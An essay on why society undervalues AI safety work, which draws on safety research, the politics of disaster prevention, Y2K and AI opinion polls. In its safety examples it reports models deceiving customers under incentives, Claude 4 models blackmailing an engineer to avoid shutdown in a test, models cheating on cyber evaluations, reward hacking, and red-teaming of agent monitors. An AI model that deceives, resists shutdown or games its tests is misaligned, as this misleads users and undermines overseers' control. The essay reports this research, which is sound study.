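# What Would Lead Society to Value AI Safety Work: Public Opinion, Elite Opinion and Change in Technology Governance

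## AI safety work and what it means for a society to value it

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who do it work for companies that build AI models, government institutes, universities and nonprofit organisations. Some of the harms come from misuse, for instance when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank's computers. Others come from the systems themselves, and range from ordinary errors to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. AI agents carry out long tasks by taking actions on their own. Greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

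AI safety work has no sharp boundary. One overview, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers assessing risks, including loss of control, and specifying, building and verifying systems. Some of this work is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. This overlap allows safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product work or publicity as progress on safety.

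Like other prevention, AI safety work succeeds when harm does not happen, so its results are hard to see. A society therefore might not pay for it, respect the people who do it, or let them delay or block a profitable product.

### Three examples of the work

To test a model for dangerous abilities, researchers try to get it to do something harmful where it can do no damage. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes such a test. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network,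 and an error in the set-up gave the models some extra starting access. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do if their safeguards fail, but poor evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released product. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations distinguishes between claims about ability, claims about safeguards, and claims about how models compare under equal conditions. Testers also have to check that a model did not cheat to get its score. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability.

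Research into why a model deceives must first distinguish lies from mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that a model knew what a customer was entitled to, then scored what it told the customer when it had an incentive to say something else. The paper also separated lies that arose from the incentive alone from lies that the model was instructed to tell. Of the eighteen models, some rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others did so in several kinds of business. Training that rewarded honesty lowered the rate of false claims.

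*The Point of No Return* (2026) takes up the question of when a model turns to deception. In one of its five set-ups the model plays the seller of a vehicle with a known fault, and nobody tells it to hide the fault. The researchers go through the model's written reasoning one sentence at a time and calculate

Δₖ = p(deceptive | sentences 1 to k) − p(deceptive | sentences 1 to k−1),

that is, how much sentence k changes the probability that the model ends up deceiving. If the probability stood at 0.2 after six sentences and 0.8 after seven, the seventh sentence would have a Δ of 0.6, and a researcher would look there for the turn.

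Finding the turn does not give the cause, which may lie in the training itself. Developers train models on scores that only approximate what people want, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces flattery and fabricated reasoning to that mismatch. In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training had spilled over into it, or the safety training had left a gap. They attribute the behaviour mainly to the gap. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so in a scenario with tools it fell back on expectations about AI that it had probably absorbed from science fiction. Training on close copies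 of the test, with the assistant behaving well, cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team warns against training on the test itself, since this can improve the test result without much changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The third example is the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer (one whose models are among the most capable) as a rigorous check by outsiders on the company's safety and security claims and practices, with deep access to information that the public cannot see. Part of this work is hands-on. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several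 new weaknesses. Part of it is more like refereeing a scientific paper. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's written case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The reviewers found that a staff survey central to the case provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had come in since, but they judged the company's own evidence inadequate to establish it, which an outsider could not have learned from the conclusion alone.

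### Five signs that a society values the work

"Valuing" safety work could mean almost anything, so it helps to fix on things that an observer could look for.

| Sign | What it consists of | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Budgets for safety research and testing, best measured against spending on making AI more capable | Governments, donors, companies |
| Jobs and pay | The number of secure posts, and whether a safety researcher earns what the same person could earn building products | Employers |
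| Prestige | The esteem of colleagues, universities and journalists, and the career choices of the ablest students | Peers and the wider public |
| Legal authority | Rights in law, such as a right to inspect a model, or a rule that no model may go on sale without an auditor's approval | Legislatures and regulators |
| Power to delay a product | Findings by safety workers that in practice hold up a release or stop internal use | Company executives, sometimes regulators |

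The last column shows the main reason why one sign can appear without the others. A donor can double a testing group's budget without giving it any right to see a model. A legislature can create an inspectorate and then fail to pay its inspectors enough to keep them. The signs also differ in what people give up to grant them. Praise requires no sacrifice, a research grant costs a known sum, and a delay can make a company lose its lead over a competitor. So a rise in budgets or prestige is weaker evidence of a change in values than a delay that harms those who agree to it.

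METR is an example of an organization with money but no authority. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind. Yet it depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give this access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days with a new model rather than the weeks they used to get, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Chan attributes these limits to the voluntary arrangement.

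Voluntary access can still be extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. But a company can also reduce the access it offers voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI then signed with four outside assessors, but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

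Legal authority and the power to delay also do not always go together. A regulator may have the right to block a model and never use it, and a company may hold back a model when no law requires it to. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. After testing Astra, then an unreleased model, the company could not rule out that it had a "Critical" level of cyber ability, which a model can reach by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Test results did stop work in this case, but OpenAI had written the framework, run the tests and decided how much to pause. At other companies, it is less clear who could make such a decision over management's objections.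 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies, calls it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, concludes from such arrangements that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has a duty to act on them. That seems too strong, since OpenAI acted without such a duty. His argument is more convincing when acting would cost a company far more than a partial pause. Authority also has limits. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A law that demanded those levels now would give auditors a power they could not use competently, and the audits might become the box-ticking that the paper warns of.

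### Four things that go under the name of opinion

Discussions of "public opinion on AI" often treat four attitudes as one: belief that a risk exists, support for a policy such as compulsory outside testing, salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues), and trust in the people who do the work.

A voter can, without contradiction, believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, favour a law that requires testing, choose a candidate entirely on the cost of housing, and suspect that the testers serve the companies' interests. A pollster who asked only about the risk would count this person as a supporter of AI safety work, but a politician who acted on that finding would not gain their vote. Conversely, at least in principle, a person with no view on whether AI could escape human control may still want somebody independent to check it, just as people want restaurant kitchens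 inspected without knowing what causes food poisoning.

People distrust AI safety testers for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Some doubt the testers' competence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems that change faster than the methods for evaluating them. Others doubt the testers' independence, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about both competence and independence. Better science would help with doubts about competence. To address doubts about independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before they move between auditing and industry. Still others suspect the testers' motives. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked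 some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Better tests and disclosure rules would do little about this complaint, because it concerns who the evaluators are and what they believe.

### Terms and rival views

Elite opinion means the views of people with unusual influence over AI: politicians, officials, company leaders, leading scientists and editors. It needs separate study because these people can bring about several of the five signs directly, whatever the public thinks. Elite opinion can become public opinion through party cues, which are positions that supporters adopt from a political leader. Framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, may also influence opinion. For example, the same testing law can be presented as protection for children or as a defence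 against foreign hackers.

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. It is an open question whether a near miss can serve as a focusing event. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it requires a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unlikely to make, as when a researcher gives up valuable shares by resigning over safety. A company's announcement that its own model may be dangerous is less clearly a costly signal, because it also advertises the model.

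People who want AI safety work to have higher standing disagree about what would bring that about. Some think that arguments about future harm persuade few people, and that attention, money and laws come after a disaster. Others emphasize warnings from experts and insiders, especially those who sacrifice something to speak out. In their view, these warnings persuade other elites first and reach voters later through political parties and the press. A third group thinks laws and professions come before respect. Once a company needs a qualified auditor's approval, they argue, training, salaries and esteem follow, much as they have for accountants. Opponents don't want safety work to gain standing, either because they think the risks are overstated or because they think giving safety workers more authority would slow a useful technology and entrench the companies that can best afford to comply.

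## Why preventive work earns little credit

Suppose a serious AI accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a government pays for safety work. The people doing the work think it halves the chance to 1%, while their critics think it has no effect. If ten years then pass without an accident, both sides will cite that as evidence that they were right.

If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.98¹⁰, about 82%, when the work is useless, and 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, when it is effective. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the odds that the work is effective go up by the ratio of these two chances:

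0.904 ÷ 0.817 ≈ 1.11.

A taxpayer who began with even odds should now think it about 53% likely that the work is effective. Multiplying the odds by ten would take about 227 quiet years. A single accident is twice as likely in any given year if the work is useless, so it halves the odds and cancels the evidence from about 68 quiet years. Yet effective work would have nearly halved the chance of at least one accident in the decade, from 18% to 10%. Judging by the quiet years alone, even a perfectly fair public would give the safety workers very little credit for that reduction.

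### Voters and natural disasters

Floods, storms and fires are common enough to show how an actual public treats prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the country's roughly 3,100 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency plans for earthquakes. Then they estimated

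V = county effect + year effect + β₁·damage + β₂·relief + β₃·preparedness + β₄·previous V + error,

where V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the sitting president's party. Damage and the two kinds of spending cover the three years before the election, each in the form ln(dollars per person + 1), which keeps a few enormous sums from dominating the result. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a coastline exposed to hurricanes, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore depend on whether a county's vote moved when its own spending did.

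In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454, which means that an increase from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness spending was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 it averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

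Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on preparedness spending by relating the damage in each county to such spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage, about $49.4 million. This implies that a dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Adding the benefits in later cycles, after allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, raised their estimate to about $15. The standard error on the 0.105% estimate implies a 95% range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return, so even the bottom of the range would repay the money. The estimated return is also an average, and the next project would probably return less than those the government had already chosen.

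When Healy and Malhotra split the spending by recipient, they found that only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, won the president's party no more votes than preparedness spending did. Because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, we cannot tell from these data whether voters are indifferent to prevention itself or respond only to direct payments.

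Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found much the same pattern among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on municipal budgets but did not help the mayors at the polls.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, accept that prevention brings few votes but dispute the conclusion that voters do not want it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or declined to. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

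People give up nothing by favouring an imaginary governor, so the team also looked for state referendums solely about preparedness for natural disasters. It found eleven, of which voters had approved nine, a rate similar to that for other referendums. Both papers discuss one of these measures, a $4.1 billion flood-control bond in California in 2006. Gilens and colleagues cite it as a sign that people vote as they tell pollsters they will. Beforehand, 60% of likely voters with an opinion favoured the bond, and 64% of voters then approved it. Healy and Malhotra stress the timing. Experts had warned in January 2005 that California's levees were a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year.

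The survey and the election results can both be right, because survey respondents read what the governor spent, whereas real voters may never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, but Healy and Malhotra could not test it because they had no measure of media coverage.

For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) ran an experiment in the flood-prone south of Malawi, asking people to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates whose records on floods varied at random. Participants gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but they valued the two about equally when they also learned that the efforts had worked. People who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed over the experiment's six rounds also seemed to become more willing to reward it. Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention but expect it to fail.

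Information appears to affect support for preparedness more than experience of disaster does. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, a study of 2,618 Americans, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. In two experiments, however, facts about what a protective measure would cost and how much damage it would prevent changed people's support for it. Direct experience of the benefit may also build support. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City withstand water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it gave more votes to the party responsible than similar neighbourhoods that did not. The likely reason is that residents came to depend less on poor water sources, a benefit they could notice for themselves,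 unlike a flood prevented by a levee.

Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. An official who believes this has little reason to publicise preventive work, so voters still don't hear about it.

### Firefighting inside organisations

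Managers can see far more of the work than voters can, but many still neglect prevention. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why with a model based on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. In the model, output depends on the hours people spend on production and on the capability of the process, which is how much each hour yields. Capability grows when people find and remove the causes of defects, and decays when nobody maintains it.

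When output falls short of the target, managers can push for more work now or invest in improvement. Improvement has a more lasting effect, but it takes months in a simple process and can take years in product development. Customers are waiting, so managers push for more work. Once staff have no spare hours, they start to skip maintenance, training and documentation.

Cutting maintenance to raise output works for a while, which makes it dangerous. A hypothetical team that spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on production and 8 on maintenance can raise output by 25% at once by dropping the maintenance. If its capability then decays by 3% a month, output falls below its old level in the eighth month. The managers then face a bigger shortfall than the one they started with, they may not connect it with the lost maintenance, and the obvious remedy is to put more pressure on the team. Repenning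 and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can also run in the other direction, when a team uses the time it saves through improvement to make further improvements, but this did not happen in most of the organisations they studied.

Praising and promoting people for fixing crises makes the trap harder to leave. An engineer who works through the night to restart a production line earns the boss's gratitude and has a good story to tell, while a colleague whose line never stopped gets no such recognition. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* describes companies as conditioned to reward "the heroes who put out the fires", and quotes the interviewee whose complaint became the title of Repenning and Sterman's paper.

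Case studies and simulations can show how such a loop works but not how common it is. AI companies seem to meet the conditions for it. They release products under heavy competitive pressure, and a developer who cuts a week of testing saves that time immediately, while any harm comes later and may be hard to trace to the cut. Outside evaluators described shrinking test periods to Axios, and these may partly reflect this kind of shortcut.

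### Near misses

People often take a near miss as proof of safety, although it reveals a danger without the harm and so should be good news for those who work on prevention. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager who had escaped failure by luck got ratings similar to those of the successful one, while the manager who had failed got significantly different ratings.

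In further experiments, participants who knew of a near miss chose a riskier course than those who did not. Survival is slight evidence of safety, as the ten quiet years show, so it could justify some of that choice. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and were therefore acting on a sense of security that their own estimate did not support. Expertise may not prevent this. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a later study of floods and hurricanes found the same tendency among professional risk experts.

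How people interpret a near miss, however, affects what they do next. In an example from PreventionWeb, a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, and the owner can conclude either that the house is well protected or that only the tree saved it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin compared these two interpretations in *How Near‐Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using scenarios that included hurricane evacuation and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The AI agent incidents of 2026 can be interpreted either way.

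Near misses do not automatically raise the standing of safety work. Someone has to explain accurately how close the harm came and what stopped it. If a safeguard worked as designed, the people who built it deserve some credit, and presenting the incident as pure luck would deny them that credit.

### The dispute over Y2K

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the best-known case in which people still disagree about whether prevention worked or the danger was never great. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read "00" as 1900. They might then miscalculate a person's age or the interest on a loan, or stop running. Programmers expanded years to four digits or made programs treat low numbers as years in the 2000s, then tested the changes by setting clocks forward. Many organisations replaced whole systems. Estimates from the time put the worldwide cost at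 $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Some of that money went on equipment the organisations would soon have needed anyway.

When the date came, essential services kept running nearly everywhere, but some systems failed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome in more than 150 pregnancies, and the Pentagon temporarily could not process information from some of its spy satellites.

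People who had overseen the Y2K repairs credited their work for the calm that followed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) wrote of "a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation". Both bodies had an obvious interest in that verdict, though it may still be right.

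Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less or started late, and had few serious failures. Many small firms in richer countries also did little and suffered no great harm. Sceptics can also point to a forecast the same Senate committee made in March 1999. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* records that the committee expected only "a bump in the road" at home and the most serious effects abroad. The committee was especially worried about Russian nuclear power and missile systems, but no disaster followed in Russia.

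The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, responded in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them. That is plausible for a billing error but much less so for a power cut. A stronger reply is that the countries that spent little also depended less on computers, and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had already made to their software and equipment at other customers' expense. Their experience is therefore fair evidence that some of the spending elsewhere was excessive, but weak evidence that nobody needed to repair anything.

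A quiet New Year cannot decide between the two views, because both predict it. Other observations could:

| What to look at | Expected if the repairs prevented serious harm | Expected if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired copies of important programs, run with the clock set to 2000 | Many stop or corrupt essential records | Most run normally or show trivial faults |
| Similar organisations that made no repairs and bought no repaired software | More failures, and worse ones | About as many failures as elsewhere |
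| Systems that the repair teams missed | Serious failures that take days to fix | Small failures that take minutes to fix |
| The cost of waiting for a fault and then fixing it | Higher than the cost of repair in advance | Lower than the cost of repair in advance |

The answers can differ, since a country could have been right to repair its electricity grid in advance and wrong to check every office photocopier. Companies that set their computer clocks forward before making repairs had the kind of evidence described in the top row. Their results, collected and published, would have been far stronger evidence than the calm of 1 January.

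The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is similar to the trial of an unrepaired program. The test didn't measure how often people would have misused the models' abilities, so it doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

### How to make prevention visible

Publishing near misses is the easiest remedy, provided that people report them. Aviation gets people to do so partly by keeping their reports confidential. Peter Madsen found that NASA staff recorded near misses better when leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Staff were reporting few near misses in the period when foam debris fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia. A low count can thus mean that an organisation is safe or that its staff keep quiet, and a company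 that publishes every near miss may look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none. To compare the totals, readers would need to know how hard each company looks for incidents.

Comparison groups can show what happens without preventive work. A company with a new safeguard against fraud could switch it on for a random half of its customers first and publish the losses in both halves. Such a test would be quick and persuasive for common, limited harms. It is useless for a catastrophe, because no one could ethically withhold the protection and a loss of control over AI might harm both groups at once.

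Governments can also make preventive work easier to notice. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and between the 1996 and 2000 elections the change in their vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. It fits the results from Malawi and Mexico City, where people gave credit for prevention once they could see it.

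For rare disasters the most promising approach is to measure smaller failures that happen often. Suppose that a company's AI agents attempt a forbidden action 40 times a year, and that effective safety work would halve this to 20. If the attempts occur independently and only 20 are seen in the following year, the odds that the work is effective rise by a factor of

(20 ÷ 40)²⁰ × e²⁰ ≈ 460,

compared with 1.11 for ten years without an accident. The misbehaviour rates from Anthropic's blackmail tests are measurements of this type. But the calculation concerns the attempts only. It tells the public about serious accidents to the extent that the same causes lie behind both, and training on the test itself, which Anthropic's team warned against, would weaken that link.

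## What the public and elites think about AI risk today

Most Americans say they are worried about AI and want rules to make it safer. Far fewer count it among the issues that matter most to their vote, and hardly any have much trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, since a voter can fear an AI catastrophe but still vote based on the cost of housing. It is harder to tell how firmly people hold each view, because their answers depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

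### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some of the most recent US figures. Pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), while warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. They found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

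The 73% total in the headline is the share of Americans who were concerned, not the share who expect a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, as can someone who puts it at 50%. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people feel strongly.

When asked to choose which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans who use AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. AI safety work covers both dangers. Testing a model for hacking ability addresses human misuse, and research on loss of control addresses autonomous agents.

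The public also distinguishes between uses of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March. It found that 42% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years, 17% expected a good effect, and 32% expected an equal mixture. But 57% thought AI would help medical research, while only 19% thought it would help the economy and 17% thought it would help mental health.

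In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

### Why safety rules get such high support

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Vigers and Lall report a similar result from a Gallup poll in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In that poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and only 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible at the expense of such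 rules. Majorities in both parties preferred keeping the rules, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans in favor.

Both questions mention a downside, slower development, which makes them better than simply asking whether safety is good. But the roughly two-thirds of Americans who already think AI is moving too fast will see a slowdown as a second reason to say yes. A harder test would name a sacrifice respondents would feel, such as spending their tax money or waiting two more years for a medical treatment. Most people expect AI to help medical research, so the delay would be a real loss to many of them.

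Vague wording also raises support. In the Quinnipiac survey, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish "guardrails", a word that can cover anything from a warning label to a licence. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Each respondent could picture a rule they liked, so any actual bill would lose the support of some respondents.

Pollsters also get high figures when people rate one goal at a time. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, as did majorities about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, although governments often do.

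The Gallup survey shows how many people want things that may conflict. Along with the 80% who would keep safety rules at the expense of speed, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 59% of adults must hold both views, since

80% + 79% − 100% = 59%.

People can consistently want both a lead over China in AI and rules for AI. But a politician who opposes a safety law by citing competition with China is appealing to a goal that most of the law's supporters share.

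Fewer people take a position when they can easily say that they don't know. In a US survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and most of the rest were unsure. In the Annenberg survey, almost everyone gave an opinion: 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The first question concerned future rules and the second past action, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the 65% have thought about the matter and made up their minds.

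### What forced choices add

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains a useful set of forced-choice questions, in which respondents pick one of two policies instead of approving or rejecting a single one. The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation of advanced AI, although it describes its work as independent research. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10–11 June 2026 and reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

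The institute first asked people whether they agreed with three statements. It found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch if no one mentions a drawback. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a person who accepts only one of them cannot answer accurately.

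Support was lower, but still well above half, when the institute offered a specific alternative.

| Policy A | Policy B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
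| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Much of the apparent support for AI bans seems to be opposition to leaving AI without rules. In this survey, 63% of voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI, until research proved the systems safe, to no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when they could have standards instead. The data centre questions give the clearest evidence of this shift, because the institute described the ban in identical words both times and support still fell by 19 points.

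The Quinnipiac survey supports the same conclusion. Given four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. So roughly three in four want less speed, but most of them choose the milder option when it is offered.

Forced-choice questions can also mislead, because the wording of the options can influence the result. Here the option of mandatory standards was described as stopping people from making bioweapons with AI and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Standards were also the middle option between two extremes, and many people like a compromise. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support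 was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what AI safety institutes do. Even so, 59% favoured this testing and 23% opposed it, so a majority probably does support testing, though a smaller one than the 86% who like off switches.

Poll results for smaller groups warrant more caution than the totals. The AI Policy Institute found that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and older. An AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune found the opposite, with more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The pollsters asked different questions and recruited respondents in different ways. A campaign that assumes either young or old people are more likely to support AI safety would need better data than this.

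### A harder test in seven countries

A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features of a proposal so that researchers can work out how much each one matters, which a forced choice between two fixed policies doesn't show. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

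Each participant saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety from AI harm or innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, participants read a short text that described the benefits and risks of AI in that field at similar length. They then chose the proposal they preferred in each pair.

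Because chance decided which features appeared together, a simple average isolates the effect of each one. For safety the average is

MM = E[chosen | the proposal aims at safety],

the share of all safety proposals that participants chose, whatever their other features. Lundgren and Tallberg call this a marginal mean. With two proposals in every pair and equal numbers of both types, the shares for safety and innovation must average 50%. The gap between them was about 12 percentage points, so participants chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. The gap was roughly four times as large as the effect of who wrote the rules or whether they applied across borders.

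These percentages understate the preference somewhat. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety could not decide the choice. If p is the share of the remaining pairs in which safety beat innovation, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56,

which gives p ≈ 0.605. When people had to choose between a proposal for safety and a proposal for innovation, then, they chose safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but a long way from the 80% or 86% that American pollsters report. Some of the difference comes from the other countries and some from careless answers, since 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check. Leaving those people out made the preference only slightly stronger, though. The main reason is probably that innovation is something people want, whereas "no regulation" and "reducing rules" sound like things to avoid.

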